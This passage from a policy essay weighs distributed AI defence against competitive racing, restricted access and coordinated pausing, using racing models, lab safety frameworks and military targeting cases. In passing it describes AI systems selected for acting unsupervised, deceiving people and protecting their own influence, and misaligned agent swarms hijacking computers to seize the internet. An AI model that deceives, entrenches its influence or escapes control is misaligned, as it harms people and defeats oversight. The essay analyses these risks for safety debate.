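Having only a few models makes it possible to test each one extensively. AISI could run eight models through a hundred simulated scenarios, but not thousands of models. When a company finds a fault in a closed model, it can also correct the fault for every customer at once. A defender can keep much of this benefit by using a well-tested model for daily work and having a second one ready, preferably an open-weight model from another developer. A small hospital would probably need someone else to choose, test and maintain the second model.

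## Competitive pressure to relax checks and remove human oversight

An organisation in a hurry may not take the time to choose and test a second model. This is part of a wider problem for distributed defence, because the rivalry that Zuckerberg relies on to keep everyone in check also rewards taking fewer precautions. A developer that tests for a month less can release its model before its rivals, and an army whose AI acts without waiting for approval can strike before one whose officers review every decision. If everyone else takes fewer precautions to keep up, the well-meaning majority ends up with less-tested AI and less human oversight, and one of its members may accidentally cause a catastrophe.

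This objection can hold without a malicious actor, but only if skipping precautions gives an advantage too large for competitors to ignore and some of the resulting accidents are catastrophic rather than merely expensive.

### Accidents by well-meaning people

Suppose 1,000 careful organisations run AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of a disastrous accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If competition made everyone a little more careless and raised each organisation's chance to 0.3%, the chance of at least one accident would be 95%.

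The formula is the same as for repeated attacks, but here a larger well-meaning majority increases the risk, because each additional organisation could cause an accident. If the 0.1% were an annual figure, there would be about one disastrous accident a year. By comparison, Righetti expected roughly one capable biological attempt a century from lone attackers and very small groups without AI coaching.

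The 0.1% and the 1,000 are only illustrations. With ten such organisations, the chance of an accident is about 1%. The calculation excludes the billion people who use AI to plan holidays and write letters, because their mistakes can't kill millions. But Zuckerberg wants everyone to have superintelligence, and that would greatly increase the number of people whose mistakes could kill millions, unless their agents also prevented each other's accidents.

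So far the known accidents have been small. The break-in at Hugging Face and the attack during AISI's exercise both came from well-meaning tests of models' hacking ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He doesn't show how he arrived at the timeline or the damage estimate.

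### How far a race would cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety n teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a weak team can win by being reckless when μ is small.

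Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or never start if μ is at least en. With five teams, a μ of 2 and an e of 1, they all choose a safety level of 0.4,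 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

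This race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about capability. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, where D is its lead over the second team, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. The leader therefore takes large risks when its lead is small.

Lower enmity between teams greatly reduces the danger. With five teams, halving enmity (e) cuts it from 60% to 20% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two cases. Extra teams can also reduce the danger in one situation, when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and e at 1, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that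 case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

In the model, one team wins the race for good. Zuckerberg hopes instead that several developers will keep overtaking each other, with no final winner. Coming first would then be worth less, but developers would repeat the gamble with every new AI system, and those in second and third place could also cause disasters. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which Zuckerberg denies.

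### Developers racing to release

Even so, Zuckerberg provides some of the best evidence that developers feel this pressure. In the August essay Meta published, he describes a dilemma that will arise once AI systems can improve themselves: any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will "inherently fall behind". He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive at self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. But the amount they must devote to self-improvement to stay competitive depends on how much the least cautious rival devotes to it.

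Zuckerberg also writes that competitors copy innovations within months, that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could put American leadership at risk. A developer who believes this has a strong reason not to spend an extra month on testing. But he allows that American companies could take more time over new risks if they were more than a few months ahead, which is how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

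Several companies allow for competitive pressure in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what they will do before releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

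A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

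There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. If anybody can already download a model that helps to build a weapon, one company protects few people by refusing to sell a similar model. But developers can repeat this argument with every release. Suppose the least careful company lowers its standard, the others move most of the way towards it, and the cycle repeats. Each step adds little danger, but after five steps the whole industry is much less careful. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it.

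Companies sometimes accept delays despite competitive pressure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. The post also points out that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic had legal reasons to describe these risks accurately.

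### Companies and armies that hand over decisions

The physicist Max Tegmark described a second route to catastrophe in 2023, in the same series of Hub interviews in which LeCun predicted that good people would have better AI. Tegmark argued that once AI is better than people at running a company, companies that keep human chief executives will lose to companies that don't. He expected the same to happen to armies without AI generals, and to governments. People would then lose control without any AI having to seize it.

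Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, some way of copying traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. He reasons that businesses will keep and copy the systems that make money and drop the rest. He expects this to favour systems that act without supervision, deceive people when that is useful, and protect their own influence, even if no developer wants those traits.

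The comparison with nature is weaker than it looks, because developers can choose which traits to keep and nobody does this for wild animals. AI development may be more like dog breeding, which has mostly produced obedient dogs. But breeders also gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked them, and the flat faces make it hard for the dogs to breathe. Developers competing for customers could similarly favour what buyers notice over what keeps the system safe.

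*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the loss of control might be hard to reverse. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could drift away from what people want, and people would have less power to object. For example, a government that got its revenue from automated companies would have less to fear from a general strike. Giving everyone a loyal personal agent wouldn't fully solve this, because the agent can't make others need its owner's work.

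These arguments assume that whoever removes people from decisions gains by it, which is often untrue. If a bank lets an AI agent approve loans alone and the agent lends to people who never repay, the bank will soon hire reviewers again. Companies can lose to competitors by reviewing too little as well as too much, provided they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. The danger is greatest when other people bear those consequences, as they do in war.

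The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help soldiers choose targets. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that an Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The unit's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared them equally.

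In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in press reports blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released any findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

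Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A person can make the final decision after an hour's study or ten seconds, so his statement doesn't show how much review there was. The number of strikes doesn't show this either, because many officers can review targets at the same time, and planners may have chosen most of the targets long before the war.

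### Defending at machine speed

Defenders may have to give up some oversight even if they aren't competing with other defenders, because they need to respond as fast as the attacker moves. The Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled the number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the number would have grown about 130-fold while a defender spent one minute approving a response. One person reading the 17,000 events in the Hugging Face record at 30 seconds each would have needed about 142 hours.

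Biological attacks create much less pressure to remove human oversight. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows by about 15% a day, so officials can spend an afternoon discussing an AI's advice before closing schools.

A human check also helps less than it seems to when the person has almost no time to decide. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. They could have refused, but they had little to go on except the system's mistaken classification.

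Hospitals and power companies would do better to set rules for their AI agents in advance and review the results afterwards than to have a person hurriedly approve each action. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic. People wrote these rules when they had time to think, which may give them more control than a minute's review would.

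This works best for actions that people can undo. If an agent wrongly disconnects an office computer, somebody can reconnect it later. But if people review a missile launch only afterwards, their oversight can't prevent the harm. Rules also have to cover cases their writers didn't imagine, and attackers can exploit the rules. If a hospital's agent disconnects every machine that looks infected, an attacker can shut the hospital down by making all its machines look infected.

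Defenders have already caused one major accident by moving quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main software, but not this kind of update, because it was meant to keep up with new attacks. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages, which limits the damage from a faulty one but gives attackers a little more time.

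### What customers and courts reward

Zuckerberg's main reply is that competition rewards safety. In a post on X on 15 September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) repeated his argument that customers will reject agents they can't trust and wrote that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He added that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He also wants more independent evaluators, and he encourages other companies to follow Meta in committing most of their computing power to serving people.

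LeCun had said something similar in his interview with The Hub. He compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, and said nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines because people won't want them.

If they are right, the racing model's central assumption is wrong, or at least too strong. In the example with five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20% if customers' preference for safer products cancels half of what a team gains by cutting corners. If the preference cancels 60% of the gain, no team cuts corners. So this reply can work even if customers don't put safety above everything else.

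Competition for staff may also help. Amodei says that when someone joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few people did so, he says, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear.

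Customers care most about their own safety, so they may keep an agent that harms strangers. A bank has little reason to pay extra for an agent that is less likely to help start an epidemic, since the bank would get only a tiny part of the benefit. Jet engines are a poor example of competition making products safer, because airlines can't choose a cheaper, untested engine. Aviation authorities must first certify every type of engine under a rule that applies to all manufacturers.

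Liability could in principle make companies pay for harm to strangers, and it works well when the company can afford the damages. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it would rather take the risk than spend $2 billion on precautions. Insurance could help if insurers demanded safeguards, but they would also struggle to pay $10 trillion. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants to keep existing liability but disagrees that it is enough on its own.

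Zuckerberg's example of Muse shows that a company can slow down alone. It is weaker evidence of what happens when the delay threatens a lead, because Meta was behind its main competitors for much of that time. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, argues that Meta has since caught up. If it now gains ground by putting speed before safeguards, more careful companies will have to choose between keeping their precautions and keeping their competitive position. Yank-Jacobs is openly hostile to Zuckerberg, but any strong competitor that gained ground this way would create the same pressure.

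### Whether common rules remove the penalty

If one developer waits 60 days before using a new model and its rivals don't, it may lose all of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values so highly. If they all wait, their order stays the same. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Each developer may do better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

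*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed one way to relieve this competitive pressure. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause certain work. Other developers would be notified and pause related work, and nobody would resume until adequate precautions were in place.

Three years later, leading companies began asking for something like this themselves. According to Axios, the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, and Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Amodei's essay in September set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would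 try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, adds that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and again suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Musk's idea would make good use of rivalry, since competitors have a strong incentive to find faults in each other's models. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

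The first step is the only one that companies can take alone, and it has progressed the most. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Such evaluators matter because no company wants to slow down and then find that its rivals haven't. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said that coordination must let companies verify that competitors have slowed, and that nobody can use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, which suggests it would be better for an evaluator to confirm that a company is obeying the rules without revealing how far ahead it is.

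The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and may lengthen this over time. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

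Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the training delay, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait.

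Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor the same day. But the company recommends at least 60 days for everyone and adopts 14 when acting by itself, which is much as we would expect if the competition objection were right. It is still doing more than the crudest form of the objection implies, since a company that cared only about winning wouldn't wait at all.

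The other two steps depend on governments. Amodei says that some useful agreements between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he doesn't want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Company chiefs did sign a safety statement at the White House in September. Trump described it as "morally binding", but Yank-Jacobs calls it toothless and says Zuckerberg wrote it.

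The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France announced on 9 November, went a little further towards common rules. Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, which attended the meeting.

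ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. The signatories will develop a common way to evaluate models for misuse and loss of control, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and will set up ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

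Some of these promises would reduce the reward for cutting corners. A company that skips tests will look worse if its competitors publish theirs in the same format, and clearer liability would make accidents more expensive. But none of them limits how quickly a company may release a model or sets a level of danger at which everyone must stop. The declaration is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he has nothing against its contents, but that it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

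Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign in Paris. A company that signed and later held back a dangerous model could still lose its customers to a competitor that hadn't signed.

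## Whether restricting access is safer than spreading it

A company that holds back a dangerous model also keeps it from people who would have used it for defence. Supporters of distributed defence think this loss is too great. Their sixth premise is that restricting AI would be worse than spreading it, because restriction would concentrate power. But hardly any of their opponents want to withhold AI completely. Most of the opponents' proposals restrict particular abilities, for a few months or for unvetted users, and some don't restrict access at all.

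### How much a restriction has to achieve

Suppose attackers make a hundred serious attempts and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 63%. Now suppose restricting access prevents 90 of those attempts but leaves defenders with weaker AI. Society is still safer if defenders have more than about a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining ten. In general, cutting attempts to a tenth is worthwhile unless each remaining attempt becomes about ten times as likely to succeed.

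Whether restrictions meet that seemingly easy standard depends on who is making the attempts. Restrictions work best against amateurs, who can use only what others release. In the earlier example of 99 amateurs and one hostile state, stopping every amateur would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 55% to 50%, because the state can build its own model or steal one.

The table compares the main proposals by what they change.

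| Proposal | Number of attempts | Stopping rate | Defenders who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give vetted defenders new models first | Delayed | Higher, if owners install repairs | A few find the flaws, but every owner must install repairs |
| Give government models during training | Little change | Higher for critical systems | Fewer, if government engineers do the work |
| Leave attack material out of training | Fewer by amateurs | Little change | No change |
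| Reserve the most powerful AI for a few independent laboratories | Fewer | Higher, if their defences reach everyone | A handful of laboratories, plus whoever uses their defences |
| Speed up protective technology | Fewer, if attackers expect to fail | Higher | Fewer, where protection is automatic |
| Make society more resilient | Little change | Higher, because fewer attacks become catastrophes | Many institutions |
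| Monitor everyone | Fewer | Much higher | Police in every country |

### Letting defenders go first

OpenAI announced plans for a trusted-access programme in December 2025 and opened it the following February. The best-documented head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of partners (Willison, 2026). The company thought the model was so good at hacking that the software industry needed time to prepare. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, got access through Project Glasswing.

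The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and there the work slowed down at every step.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
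|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | About 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The last figure is low partly because many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. Some maintainers also couldn't keep up and asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In three weeks, companies repaired more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already publicly available. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those were serious, and it thinks the work went faster largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Even so, releasing a good model widely may sometimes get more flaws fixed than restricting the best model to a few users.

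In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many rivals to have models similar to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, though OpenAI had needed about a month. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and that a source considered it roughly equal to Mythos.

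Vetted defenders had Mythos Preview for about two months before Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5, to everyone. The company still kept the related Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

About 200 organisations is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced tools. But a small programme can still protect everyone who installs the repairs it produces. It also helps if the partners can tell others about the flaws they find. Their first agreements with Anthropic included confidentiality rules, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic later relaxed these so that partners could warn outsiders.

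According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), vetted security companies may now use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell. This gives OpenAI a way to reach organisations that would never apply for access themselves. A small hospital, for example, could benefit without employing anyone who understands the model.

Vetting also deals with the problem Hugging Face had when closed models refused to examine the record of an attack. OpenAI lets approved defenders analyse malicious software and check repairs, but still blocks requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. OpenAI requires these defenders to protect their accounts against phishing, because a criminal who took over an approved account would get the same help.

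### How long a head start lasts

A head start over people who download their models lasts until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measure of this lag, based on scores on a general index of AI ability. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released.

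These figures measure general ability, and open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, trails by 6-7 months. The gap may depend on the length of the attack. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

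For hacking, six months after a closed model's public release is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag. If vetted defenders get the model two months before the public, as the Glasswing partners did, their head start is about eight months. That is long enough to find and repair many flaws, but it is only about half the 491 days that American health care organizations take on average to patch one.

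Publishing a fix can also end the head start early. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. So a flaw that only the best closed model could find may become usable by a much weaker model as soon as the fix is public.

The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of nine months if Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

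Zuckerberg fears that delaying releases would let foreign developers overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models after release. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held every model back for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from them. If so, longer head starts would do less to help foreign developers catch up than Zuckerberg thinks, though those developers could still learn from stolen secrets or published research during the delay.

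Not everyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one version of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end chips. This is the same obstacle for a village clinic as for an angry amateur, who would have to rent the computers.

Developers could also lengthen the head start by leaving attack material out of the training data of open-weight models. This may do little against hacking, because a model that is very good at writing and understanding code can probably work out much of what is missing. It may work better against biological attacks, which depend more on particular facts and laboratory techniques.

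### Government access during training

In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg proposes that companies give the government a head start by sharing checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training. Government staff and engineers lent by the companies would use the checkpoints to find and repair flaws in critical systems. Companies would still release finished models on schedule.

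The value of this plan depends on how early a model becomes good at hacking. If it already has most of its ability three months before release, the government gets almost three months. If the last weeks of training add most of the ability, the government may find the easy flaws but miss the ones that attackers will find with the finished model. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, since he also allows that the government may need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, which is hard to guarantee without sometimes delaying a release.

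The US government has considered something similar. In May 2026 President Trump was expected to sign an order to share flaws found by AI models with critical institutions before the models became public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the signing was postponed after Trump and the industry objected. The White House later introduced a voluntary review of some closed models for hacking risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the review reportedly doesn't cover open models, which can't be recalled after release.

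### Bengio's network of laboratories

Although Bengio criticises the case for distributed defence, he agrees in his 2023 answers to common questions that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help to counter a rogue one. He would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, because giving more people access to such a system creates more chances for it to go wrong.

Bengio worries most about a sudden jump in AI capability. Someone might discover a better algorithm, run it with the enormous computing power and data companies already have, and produce an AI far more capable than any other. A billion people with older AIs might then be unable to restrain it. Bengio compares those in charge of such a system to people holding dynamite. He wants them to follow strict procedures, with a committee deciding what to ask the AI in its first tests.

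*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies to build safe AI for defence. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories' rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else, so that attackers couldn't design around them. They would share useful discoveries in fields such as medicine with outside researchers and companies.

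He wants several laboratories because any one of them could fail. If one created a rogue AI, the others could defend against it with AIs at least as capable. If one country stopped being a democracy, the others could balance its power. This is Zuckerberg's balance of power with perhaps ten members instead of billions, each with the staff and money to test its AI properly.

Sharing everything has drawbacks, though. If each of ten laboratories has a 99% chance of keeping the network's secrets, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them leaks. Laboratories that share their methods may end up with the same flaw. The network would also have to compete with companies that already have the best models and a lot of money.

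The requirement to show that a system is safe is also harder to meet than it sounds. An AI that always obeys its owner is safe in one sense, but would have been very dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that it stays safe after strangers retrain it. As long as nobody knows how to do this, a limit that Bengio intends to be temporary could last indefinitely.

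### Stronger defences without gatekeepers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid choosing between dangerous unrestricted access and control by a few. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He prefers protections that don't give anyone power over the people they protect, such as cleaner indoor air and provably secure software. Ventilation works equally well against a virus whether a terrorist or a government released it, and nobody has to decide who should be protected.

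Buterin also asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather see very advanced AI monopolised by a single group or delayed by ten years. He ran the poll nine times, varying the group that would control the AI, and a majority chose delay every time. His followers are not typical of the public, but the result suggests that many people who distrust central control would accept slower progress to avoid it.

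Defensive acceleration doesn't give defenders more time, and many protective technologies take years to spread. Buterin acknowledged this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he suggested an emergency brake that would stop AI chips from working unless several international bodies signed a fresh approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so no government could use the brake to stop its rivals' machines while its own kept running.

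Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that governments could keep AI away from bad actors for long, and thought that trying would leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. So they preferred defences closer to the harm. For example, when a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan it for suspicious links.

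Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take nearly the opposite view. They warn that spreading AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from these actors, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear weapons.

Resilience is the better approach to attacks that society can recover from, and it helps even when a restriction fails. It is less convincing against an engineered epidemic, unless it includes defences already in place when the epidemic starts. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI has effects. That gives society time to adapt, but it may slow defenders more than attackers. Unlike a group of five terrorists, a hospital has to go through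 budgets, contracts and staff training before it can use a new tool.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom's remedies for a world in which a few people could destroy civilisation go much further than restricting AI. He thinks such a world would need police who could stop almost any attack while it was being prepared, and global governance strong enough to keep any country from sheltering attackers. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to a human officer.

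If it worked, this would raise the stopping rate more than any other proposal. But even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose there are a hundred attackers among 8 billion people. If the system detects 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000, it flags 80,000 innocent people along with 99 attackers. Officers could investigate 80,000 people, but a government could also use the same recordings to find its critics.

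Bostrom recognises that surveillance on this scale could help a tyrant and that a world government could become permanently oppressive. He argues that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, going without them would be worse. That is plausible for his imaginary bomb, but it is a poor reason to build the system now, when very few people have tried to cause mass death and most countries still lack much less intrusive measures, such as mandatory DNA screening.

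### The danger of concentrated power

The strongest objection to restricting access concerns the people who would control the AI. Until now, a would-be dictator has needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order or warn the public. A small group with sole access to very powerful AI might not need most of these people. Bengio concedes that licensing and limits on open models could leave those who control a few laboratories with "dangerously excessive power". Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other AI could then keep theirs in check.

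Restricting access may be unsafe even if the people who first control it have good intentions. An elected government can lose to one with less respect for the law, which then inherits the controls. Whoever decides which defenders to trust can also leave out competitors, critics or foreigners. The people in charge may sincerely believe that the danger is never small enough for them to give up their power.

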